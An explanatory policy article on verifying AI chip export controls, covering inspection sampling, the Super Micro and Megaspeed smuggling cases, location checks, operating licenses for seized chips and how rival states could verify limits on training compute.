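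Each sale along these routes gives smugglers a chance to divert the chip before it reaches the final user, Feldgoise told Tavenner. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so local police have no reason to help recover a chip once it is there.

### How an on-site inspection works

The most direct way to find out whether chips are missing is to send someone to count them. Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure that BIS or an accredited private auditor could follow:

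1. Before the visit, the operator sends the inspector its export license, a list of its chips by serial number, a map of the racks, and its shipping and receiving logs. It also names the staff who will guide the visit.
2. The inspector compares these documents with the quantities in BIS's own records and chooses a random sample of serial numbers.
3. At the site, the inspector checks the guides' credentials, finds each chip in the sample, and examines its label for signs of tampering.
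4. The inspector tests that the equipment works.
5. The inspector photographs the equipment, with the time and place recorded in each image, and reports any discrepancies to BIS. BIS can use the report when it decides whether to renew a license or send someone back.

The sample in step 2 has to come from a list of the chips that should be in the building. An inspector who reads labels at random along the racks will never discover a missing chip. The list should also come from someone other than the operator, who could leave the diverted chips off it. CNAS (2025) recommends that sellers notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, which would give inspectors a much better list than they have now.

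A surprisingly small sample is enough to find a large gap. If some share of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a random sample includes at least one of them is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)<sup>sample size</sup>

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, each check has a 95 percent chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance of this happening 59 times in a row is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 5 percent, so a sample of 59 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip.

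| Share of chips missing | Missing from a site with 10,000 chips | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 14 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 500 | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |

A sample of 59 chips works about as well at a site with 100,000 chips as at one with 10,000, provided the inspector chooses each chip separately from the whole list. Opening a few servers and reading every chip inside saves time but is less likely to reveal a diversion, because smugglers usually move whole servers. An inspector who opens eight servers with eight chips each reads 64 serial numbers but has only eight chances to find a missing server. If 5 percent of the servers are gone, the chance of noticing is about 34 percent.

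### Choosing which sites to visit

These calculations assume that an inspector visits the site. If inspectors visit only one site in ten each year, chosen at random, the yearly chance of catching the operator in the example is:

0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, or about 9.5%

The chance of catching the diverted chips rises to about 39 percent over five years of independent draws, but by then the buyer has used the chips for years. Checking every chip in the building would raise the yearly chance only from 9.5 percent to 10 percent, so extra inspectors are more useful at other sites.

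Rehman points out that the Chip Security Act's option of "periodic" audits does not require random or short-notice visits, and that an operator with enough warning can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. An operator with missing chips could borrow some from another site, although their serial numbers would be wrong unless the operator also changed the labels.

BIS would struggle to visit many more sites. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as so constrained that cracking down on smuggling has proved almost impossible. Staff shortages and licensing delays could also slow the government's plans to expand chip exports, according to CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), a notice of a Bloomberg article. Sending licensing staff abroad as inspectors would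 presumably make those delays worse.

BIS therefore relies on leads to choose its targets. According to Feldgoise, these come from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers abroad. He says BIS cannot prevent all smuggling and aims to find and disrupt the large smuggling rings. US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A hidden tracker can follow a chip in transit, when the chip has no power and cannot answer a signal, but it stops being useful once somebody finds it or unpacks the box.

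### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

The sampling calculation assumes that an inspector can recognize a missing chip. A US indictment from March 2026 casts doubt on this. Prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged conspiracy to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. The replicas had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. During an inspection, one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

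Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to an intermediary, and that the intermediary sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that these servers contained about 80,000 chips, but notes that the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth of servers going to China, in April and May 2025.

If the allegations are true, a larger sample would not have helped. With at least half of the servers gone, a sample of 59 would include about 30 replicas, and an inspector who relied on stickers would pass every one. The chance of detection depends on the share missing multiplied by the chance that the inspector recognizes a replica. If 5 percent of the chips are missing, as in the earlier example, an inspector who recognizes one replica in five has a 45 percent chance of finding a problem with 59 checks.

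Turning on the machines would expose replicas like the ones in the indictment, but a more careful smuggler could put a cheap working computer inside each case. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest screening by serial number and then confirming the result with cryptographic attestation from a running chip. The inspector would send the chip a fresh challenge, which a replica could not sign without the real chip's private key, so the best version of this facility-bound check relies on a feature of the chip. A replica might forward the challenge to the real chip in China, but the inspector could prevent this by disconnecting the outside network first.

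The size of the order was another, simpler warning sign. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that a firm in Bangkok reportedly received at least about $2.5 billion worth of the servers. They would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. A seller could have asked where the firm planned to run them. In most of the alleged cases Grunewald describes, a little-known company similarly orders far more chips than it has a clear business use for and still gets them.

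### What happened at Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips, tests whether a supplier and an operator can be trusted to account for chips on their own. The case has produced many accusations, but little has been proven so far.

The US government has confirmed that it is investigating Megaspeed. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) cites a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice Departments saying that Commerce began looking into possible violations in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents visited the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*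 (2026) listed no public charges or court filings as of December 1, 2026.

Grunewald compiled these numbers mostly from press reports. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were there. Nvidia also told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

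The claim that some of the chips went to China rests on the suspicions of US officials and on journalists' unnamed sources. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. It rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal before BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on December 3 that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but that Nvidia stopped selling to it after inspections raised concerns. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports his testimony that Nvidia's inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed was reluctant to show them some of the boxes. An operator can have innocent reasons for keeping visitors away from its customers' machines, but if it chooses which boxes to open, the inspectors no longer see a random sample.

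If 50,000 of 136,000 chips were missing, a random check of only ten serial numbers would have had about a 99 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. The harder part was establishing which buildings held Megaspeed's chips, getting access to every box, and producing a count that outsiders could believe. A public list of serial numbers, each matched to a site and confirmed by someone other than the seller, would do more to settle the dispute than Nvidia's assurance that it found nearly everything.

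Nvidia also had conflicts of interest. It had sold the chips to Megaspeed and would have been embarrassed to find them in China. Huang has acknowledged a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, though he denies giving her sensitive information. These conflicts do not show that the audit was wrong, but they are a good reason to use an auditor who does not depend on the seller.

The government's handling of the case is also in dispute. In *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The department says it acted "strictly by the book". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused it of ignoring reports about Megaspeed. The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does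 not appear voluntarily on December 17, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*. A facility-bound control can produce a strong lead and still fail if the agency that receives it is slow to act, and a location signal from a chip would have to go through the same agency.

Signals from chips running in Megaspeed's data centers might have narrowed the search, because they could have shown roughly where those chips were. The rest would have sent no signal whether they were in Shenzhen or in a warehouse in Malaysia, where Nvidia says it eventually found chips, so somebody would still have had to open the boxes to check.

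### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET's study compares inspections and signals directly. Its authors, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, reviewed five kinds of method:

- physical inspections, in which somebody visits the site;
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends in a chip;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation, which can use GPS, the networks that a chip connects to, or signal delay.

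CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based location verification met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS at first accept any method that meets all four, which for now means these two.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling what each of the two methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Signal checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

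Differences in cost help explain this result. Each inspection adds travel and staff costs and covers one site on one day. A delay check has a high fixed cost but can retest each connected chip at almost no extra cost. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. If the network covered a million exported chips, even the higher figure would come to $12.50 per chip per year. Assuming an inspection costs $25,000, the same $12.5 million would pay for 500 visits a year, and most sites would still go unchecked on most days.

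A result that holds in all 10 million scenarios does not depend on any particular value the researchers tried, but it still depends on the assumptions the scenarios share. For example, a simulation that assumed owners had to answer location challenges would be of little use for judging a voluntary scheme. Detections per dollar also do not measure how strong the evidence from each detection is. An inspector who finds a dummy server has strong evidence of fraud, but a missing reply from a chip is only a lead, because a broken cable could also cause it.

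CSET's Feldgoise says that delay checks have "serious limitations" and that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling they would deter. He expects them to help by producing leads for BIS and making smugglers spend money on evasion. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the checks' accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. The companion article on costs, as summarized by CSET, concludes that the most effective approach would probably combine delay checks with small numbers of physical inspections.

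The Super Micro case supports that preference for signals as a first check. A replica with a convincing sticker may fool a visitor, but it cannot sign a challenge. If somebody had registered the 80,000 chips and required them to respond after installation, tens of thousands would have failed to do so. The intermediary could have claimed that those chips were still in storage, but this would have become harder to believe every month.

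### Following up on silence

Avellar and Grunewald propose a layered system. Delay checks would run continuously as the first layer, video inspections would periodically confirm the results, and inspectors would visit high-risk buyers and sites where something looked wrong.

The first layer makes inspections, the last layer, much more efficient. Suppose an operator in Malaysia has 10,000 registered chips and has secretly sold 500, which no longer reply. Another 100 are silent for legitimate reasons, such as repairs. Without a list of silent chips, an inspector would need to check 59 chips at random for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one diverted chip. With the list of 600, each check has a five in six chance of landing on a diverted chip, and two checks give a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. The list also gives BIS a reason to visit this operator this year, instead of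 waiting for it to be selected in a one-in-ten draw.

The operator has to produce the silent chips or explain where they are. If it says they are in a warehouse, the inspector can go there, choose a few serial numbers and ask for those chips to be powered up. For chips that have never replied, BIS could set a deadline for a first reply after delivery, so that an owner could not claim indefinitely that they were in storage. This would also catch some chips diverted before installation, though only after the deadline passed.

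Avellar and Grunewald and CSET largely agree on which methods work best, but they differ on the cheaper substitutes for a visit.

| Check | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Meets CSET's four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Yes |
| Delay-based location verification | High | Yes |
| Random return request, or mail-in inspection | High | No |
| Video inspection | Medium | No |

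Inspecting by video saves travel, but replicas are even harder to recognize on camera than in person. An operator could also replace the live picture with an AI-generated one. Avellar and Grunewald would have auditors give unpredictable instructions during the call, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Fixed cameras could sign their own footage, and each could be in view of another so that nobody could tamper with one unseen. These precautions help against fake video, but a camera still shows only the outside of a chip. Asking the chip for a signed reply during the call would partly address this limitation.

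### Asking for a chip back

Under a random return request, a chip's owner ships it out for inspection, so an inspector doesn't have to visit. In Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would draw serial numbers at random from a central registry of chips and their owners. Each owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chosen chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office through a carrier such as FedEx or DHL. Staff would check that the chips were genuine and send them back. If a chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or did not arrive, BIS would investigate or send an inspector.

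The sampling arithmetic is the same as for a visit. If 5 percent of an operator's chips are missing, 59 requests have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. Unlike a delay check, a return request works for a data center that keeps its machines off the internet. Operators already remove faulty chips, so Avellar and Grunewald expect the requests to add little work. They suggest that BIS keep a stock of spare chips to lend to owners while theirs are away.

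An owner could still cheat by putting the requested serial number on a different chip or by sending a replica. Staff would therefore need training to recognize altered chips, and an attestation check would be more reliable than a visual one. If an operator were missing 5 percent of its chips, only about three of 59 requests would be for missing ones. A smuggler who still controlled those three could try to return them before the deadline, since a courier can fly from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon. This would be much harder if the chips had passed through several brokers and the final buyer had installed them in a working cluster.

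The main expense would be at the embassies, which would need secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting costs by starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

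## When a host state or operator seizes the chips

Inspections and return requests depend on an operator that wants to buy more chips and a host state that lets inspectors in. A party that has decided to keep the chips it has can refuse both inspections and return requests. In a smuggling case, the supplier's main difficulty is finding the chips, but after a seizure it may know exactly which building they are in and still be unable to stop the new holder from using them.

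Much of the concern about American chips in unstable regions focuses on the Gulf. A planned campus in Abu Dhabi would have 5 gigawatts of power and take up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, according to Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*. The Emirati company G42 leads the project, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* projected that G42 alone would order hundreds of thousands of chips for 2026.

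### Attacks in the Gulf, but no known seizure

Evidence on seizure is limited. There appears to be no public record of a government or army taking over a large AI data center in 2025 or 2026.

However, DGA Group's *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers* (2026), a consultancy's March report, describes strikes on technology and energy infrastructure in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. An Iranian missile hit an Amazon data center in the Emirates, according to TBPN Digest's *Are Gulf data centers a geopolitical risk?* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times column.

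Published analysis has also concentrated on attacks. As the conflict loomed, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *If Compute is the New Oil*. The paper considers possible attacks on data centers, power supplies and undersea cables, as well as the diversion of chips to China, but does not discuss a Gulf government taking the chips for itself. The expert warnings Marks collected in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* focus on drones and missiles.

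The aircraft that Russian airlines kept after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine are probably a closer precedent for chip seizure than a missile strike, which destroys chips without giving anybody the use of them. Foreign leasing companies lost physical control of hundreds of planes they owned, and many of the planes kept flying without their manufacturers' support.

### Nationalization, breach, capture and theft

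Suppose a host state nationalizes a data center and sends the supplier's staff home. The chips stay where they are, and the government controls the police, the courts and usually the electricity. The supplier still has its list of chips and the customer records up to that day. BIS can stop later shipments and forbid other companies to service the machines, but neither step switches off the chips already there. Some Gulf states have proposed "digital embassies", which CSIS describes as letting foreign firms and governments keep control of their data and systems under their own national laws, but that protection lasts only as long as the host honors it.

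A chip that only reports its location adds almost no protection in this case, because it would correctly report that it was in the approved building. If the government already controls the operator, there may not be a visible takeover. An official could order the company to give the military some of its computing power, and every location check would still pass.

An operator that breaks its terms may lawfully own the chips. It might rent them to a barred customer and then turn inspectors away. In this case, the host state may still help enforce the terms. Its courts can order the operator to open the building, and its officials can cut the power. Location reports would show if the operator moved the chips, but not if it only changed its customers.

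An occupying army displaces the operator and ends the host state's protection of the site. Staff may have hours or days of warning, so the most useful facility-bound measure is one they can carry out before leaving, such as erasing the AI models stored on site or destroying the machines. Once the army holds the site, it can use the chips there or ship them home. A location check would reveal the move only if the army connected the chips to an outside network, which it has no reason to do.

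Facility-bound controls work best against ordinary theft, because the operator and the host state both want the chips back. An inventory shows which chips are missing by serial number, and the police can look for them. Thefts also involve fewer chips, since a truck holding 50 eight-chip servers carries only 400. Location reports are more useful here than in the other cases, because a thief may sell the chips to someone who doesn't know they are stolen and puts them online.

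### What a 30-day license leaves the new holder

An operating license, which a chip must renew to keep working, limits all four kinds of seizer in the same way. Suppose somebody seizes 100,000 chips with 30-day licenses, and the issuer refuses to renew any of them. If every chip had a fresh license on the day of the seizure, the new holder would get:

100,000 chips × 30 days = 3 million chip-days

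If the operator had spread its renewals evenly over the month, the chips would have an average of 15 days left, for a total of about 1.5 million chip-days. Without a chip-bound limit, and with four years of service life remaining, the new holder would get:

100,000 chips × 365 days × 4 years = 146 million chip-days

The license therefore removes about 98 or 99 percent of what the seizer would otherwise gain, but the remainder can still matter. The last column below assumes H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed.

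| Limit on the seized chips | Chip-days for the new holder | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| 7-day licenses, renewals evenly spread | 350,000 | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 30-day licenses, renewals evenly spread | 1.5 million | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 30-day licenses, all just renewed | 3 million | 1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Location reporting only, or no limit | 146 million | 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

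At most, the seizer could do about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which equals the training cap in the earlier example and is enough for one very large training run. An operator planning to break its terms would want all its licenses renewed on the same day, so an issuer has a security reason to insist on staggered renewals.

The example's result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody successfully tampers with the chips. If the new holder unlocked just 2,000 of the 100,000 chips, those could provide 2.9 million chip-days over four years, nearly as much as all the fresh licenses together. A state that controls the building has years to work on the chips in private. Even if opening thousands of them one by one is too expensive, a stolen signing key or a firmware flaw could unlock all 100,000.

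It also assumes that the issuer knows about the seizure and refuses renewal. An issuer could miss a quiet change of control more easily than a public nationalization, and each extra month of renewals gives the new holder another 3 million chip-days. Even an issuer that knows might hesitate if the data center also serves hospitals or if the host state threatens to retaliate.

No AI chip on the market is publicly known to need such a license. A government that seized 100,000 AI chips today would face only the ordinary physical limits on running a data center.

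### Spare parts, engineers and electricity

Chips fail too slowly for a ban on spare parts to matter much. At the American supercomputing center that Avellar and Grunewald cite, technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips a year. At that rate, about 98,000 of the 100,000 seized chips would still work after four years. Even if chips failed ten times as often, about 83,000 would still work.

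Network switches, power supplies and cooling pumps could cause more trouble, since one failed pump can stop many chips at once. The new holder could take parts from some servers to repair others, as airlines do with grounded aircraft. A failed chip doesn't endanger anybody, so engineers can also leave it switched off and work around it.

Losing skilled staff would probably hurt sooner. Keeping thousands of chips working together on one training run takes specialists, and foreign engineers might leave. A host state could keep local employees or hire replacements, while an occupying army might find nobody willing to help. A badly run site would still be useful for running existing AI models, because that work consists of many small jobs that need less coordination than a single large one.

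The need for electricity limits a thief much more than a host state that takes over a working site. Running 100,000 Nvidia B200s can take 120 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. A thief could not obtain that much power unnoticed, but the host state would already have it. An outside government could attack the power supply, but that would be an act of war and might harm people who had nothing to do with the seizure.

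These limits reduce what a host state or operator gains from seizing the chips, mostly by making the site less efficient over time. None of them imposes anything like the deadline that an operating license would.

### Coercion of a lawful owner

A license that expires after a seizure can also expire for an owner who has followed every rule. A government that controls the signing key could refuse renewals during a dispute over tariffs or oil production, and within 30 days the owner would lose nearly all the computing power it had paid for. The threat of refusal might be enough to make the owner give way.

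Aarne and Petrie, who support chip-bound controls, warn that governments could abuse licenses for individual devices. When discussing rival states, they also propose using the ability to disable another bloc's chips as bargaining leverage.

The two sides may also disagree about whether a seizure has happened. If an operator in the Gulf goes bankrupt and a local court awards its chips to a creditor, the court would regard this as ordinary law, but the supplier might consider it a transfer that violates its terms and stop the licenses. The holder of the signing key can enforce its own interpretation.

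Recent American policy gives host states reason to worry about how the key holder would behave. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, describes US chip policy as inconsistent, with the Trump administration relaxing some controls while Congress pushed to tighten others. It advises US allies and other middle powers to be careful about relying for their security on AI technology they do not control, and sees the growth of "sovereign AI" programs as a response.

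### The dispute over the H20

China publicly raised the fear of remote shutdown on July 31, 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip and submit supporting material. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weakened chip, for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls, and the Trump administration had allowed sales to resume weeks earlier. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that, according to the regulator, American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. The regulator also cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, invoked China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information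 laws.

Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoors. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes a broader case against backdoors and kill switches, comparing a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. No public evidence of a backdoor in the H20 appears to have emerged since.

The dispute continued after the denial. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that by August 12 Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, most strongly for government or national security work. Later that month, Huang said that China had asked about backdoors and that Nvidia had made it very clear there were none, according to a Deutsche Welle report by 德正 (2025).

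China has since restricted a much more powerful chip, the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, says Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies but Beijing then restricted imports. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. Nvidia said on November 17 that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of that generation to China and had no current plans to resume, but it did not explain why.

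This history is weak evidence that chip-bound controls drive buyers away. Nobody has shown that the H20 had such a control, and AsiaOne attributes the H200 restrictions to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology. But the dispute shows that a government can use even the possibility of a remote shutdown to discourage purchases. A manufacturer's denial has limited value, because a distrustful buyer can't easily confirm that a hidden feature is absent.

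### Buyers who might go elsewhere

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an article on the Chip Security Act, argues that built-in enforcement could help foreign chipmakers market themselves as neutral, and names France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel as countries whose companies might benefit. It draws a comparison with the F-35, an American fighter jet that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of concerns about US control through embedded software. Cost and a desire for strategic independence also affected those decisions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the software concerns mattered.

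CSIS and Nvidia also cite the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption device from the 1990s with built-in government access. CSIS says that European and Asian firms marketed alternatives by appealing to privacy and sovereignty, while American companies lost business. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Clipper Chip let the government read private communications, whereas a location check cannot read the data a chip is processing. An operating license wouldn't need to read that data either, but it would be closer to the Clipper Chip in one respect, because someone other than the owner would hold a key that the owner depends on.

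Buyers can only give up American chips if another country can supply them. LCRS Politica's *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East* argued during the debate over the Gulf deals that China could not make enough advanced chips for its own needs, let alone export them at scale. That gave Washington considerable leverage, but it may not last as Chinese production grows. According to the CSIS article on the Gulf, China offers less advanced technology with fewer export restrictions, and Gulf states continue to hedge between the United States and China.

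Whether a buyer will accept a control also depends on what it could get without one. A company that can already buy American chips freely has little reason to accept a license that expires, but one that would otherwise be refused may prefer a chip with conditions to no chip. The CAIS Action Fund points out that broad export bans push countries toward other suppliers and make the United States look unreliable.

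### A new target for attackers

Nvidia warns that hackers could exploit kill switches, partly because one flaw could affect chips everywhere. To show what is at stake, it lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and other machines that contain its processors. Most licensing proposals cover only data-center AI chips, but hospitals and airports may also rely on computing in those data centers.

If a chip obeys a shutdown command, anyone who can forge the command can switch the chip off. A chip that relies on an expiring license has no such command, and a thief who steals the issuer's key can only write more licenses. Attackers could still shut chips down by keeping the issuer offline. With 30-day licenses that owners renew at the last moment, a three-day outage would stop about one chip in ten.

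Renewing earlier would prevent this. If each chip received its next 30 days when it still had a week left, the data center could keep running for a week without the issuer. But anyone who seized the chips would get the extra time too. Chips would have an average of 22 days left at any moment instead of 15, so the seizer in the example would get 2.2 million chip-days instead of 1.5 million.

### Rules, shared keys and reporting alone

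One way for the issuer to guard against abuse is to publish the grounds for refusing a license before the sale. A contract could allow refusal only if the chips had changed hands or inspectors could not enter, and could require notice and a hearing first. Publishing these terms would address the complaint that a kill switch would be secret. The issuer's government could still change the rules later, although breaking a public promise would make its next sale harder. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states write protections against abuse into national law or even their constitutions.

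Sharing the signing authority, for example among five countries that each hold a key, protects the owner better only if few signatures are required.

| Signatures a license needs | Refusals that stop the chips | Stolen keys that forge a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

Aarne and Petrie propose that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to renew a chip's license, so that disabling the chip would take agreement among all of them. This makes coercion by one country very difficult, but it weakens the limit on seizure. If the host state or a close ally holds one of the keys, it can renew the licenses itself and get all 146 million chip-days. The signers would have to be countries that the host trusts not to coerce it but that would still act together if the host seized the chips.

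Allowing some uses without a license would also protect owners. Aarne and Petrie suggest always allowing small clusters with slow connections to run anything, and permanently approving certain work, such as running AI models that have passed safety checks. A hospital could then keep using an approved model during a political dispute. Whoever seized the chips could use the model too, but would have much more trouble training a frontier model.

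Region locking, which makes a chip depend on a nearby landmark server, also limits the supplier's discretion. Aarne and Petrie note that the servers' owner would have some control over where chips work but could not single out particular devices. After a nationalization, the supplier could turn off the nearest server, but this would also stop the chips of law-abiding neighbors who relied on it.

The remaining option is to report without disabling the chips, which is all the Chip Security Act would require under its provision on kill switches. Removing the threat of remote shutdown gives a host state less to fear, but whoever seizes the chips keeps full use of them. A supplier that chooses reporting alone relies instead on sanctions, diplomacy and the host's wish for future chips.

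Nvidia itself has moved toward required reporting. Its statement against kill switches defended "optional software features, controlled by the user", but on November 30 it announced that it would make location checks mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports. It is too early to know whether Nvidia will lose customers over this. Even if it doesn't, buyers who accept a location check might still refuse a chip that stops working when a foreign government withholds its signature.

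## Verifying an agreement between rival states

An exporter can require a buyer to accept a mechanism as a condition of sale. The United States and China could not verify an agreement with each other this way, because each could reject the other's mechanism. Each government would have to believe that a check would catch the other side's violations without exposing its own data centers to spying or sabotage.

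*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, calls the party that must show its compliance the "prover" and the party that checks it the "verifier". The prover fears that a monitoring device will be used to steal its AI models, while the verifier fears that the prover has altered the device to hide violations. In an agreement between two rivals, each state is both prover and verifier.

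Rival states would need evidence that a distrustful government could examine for itself, so a manufacturer's denial, such as Nvidia's over the H20, would not be enough.

### A cap on training runs

Several proposed agreements would limit the computing used to train any one model. Koopmanschap and Barten found strict caps in four proposals, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations. The lowest comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts revise the cap regularly, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

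Suppose two states agree on the cap used as an example earlier, 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Under the framework of Baker and colleagues, a verifier would have to establish four things:

1. The training runs that a state declares took place as described.
2. None of those runs exceeded the cap.
3. The declared data centers did no other large training runs.
4. The state has no undeclared data centers or large collections of chips.

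A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If the verifier has a 95 percent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20 percent chance of finding a secret data center, the state will build the secret data center. Its chance of getting caught is then about 20 percent, however good the other checks are.

### A chip design that both sides accept

The chip-bound way to verify the cap is to build the check into every AI chip. Aarne and Petrie explore this using FlexHEG, a proposal to seal an AI chip and a guarantee processor inside a protective enclosure. They consider several ways to develop a design that rivals could trust.

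The quickest option is for experts from both sides to review an existing design. But commercial chip makers rush to release products, and their security features may not be strong enough for a treaty. Reviewers might also miss a deliberately planted weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite two American encryption standards in which people have suspected the National Security Agency of planting one.

The states could instead design the parts together and justify every choice to each other, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure may need joint design most. Engineers can often use mathematical proofs to check software and circuit logic, but they have no comparable method for physical barriers.

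If the states can't work together that closely, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in the American processor would then achieve nothing unless the Chinese one behaved the same way. Aarne and Petrie suggest this duplication might raise the cost of the security parts from perhaps 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs, so one bloc's enclosure might go inside the other's.

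Duplication protects against false reports better than against sabotage. If the device locks whenever the processors disagree, either bloc could stop the chips by building in a fault that it can trigger later.

Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want enclosures that its rival cannot open. Aarne and Petrie would not do the same for the guarantee processor, because the bloc that made it could build in a flaw and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

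### Checking what the factory made

A trustworthy design is useful only if the factory follows it. Aarne and Petrie would station representatives of each major bloc in the factories and install security cameras. Finished guarantee processors would go to randomly chosen testing sites and travel in tamper-evident packaging. Customers would receive a random mix of devices, so that someone who slipped a compromised batch through could not arrange to buy it.

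Inspectors would also take apart a small random sample of chips. Baker and colleagues describe how a laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope, reconstruct the circuit and compare it with the agreed design. The semiconductor industry already does this to investigate failures and patent disputes. The process destroys the chip, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. To save time, a laboratory could strip many copies at once, each down to a different layer, or examine only the security module. However, Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its design code as an open research problem.

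The inspectors also have to check the first firmware that a chip runs, which the manufacturer often writes permanently into the chip. If that firmware is malicious, it can falsely report that it is trustworthy. Nvidia normally uses a signing key to approve firmware for its own chips, and a rival government would not want an American company to keep that power. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the manufacturer's key and giving the authority to a verifier that both sides have chosen.

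They are pessimistic about the security features in current and next-generation AI chips. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the technologies that it and AMD use to protect data and verify hardware. A rival state would have far better equipment than a student and much more to gain.

### Reporting a violation or refusing to run

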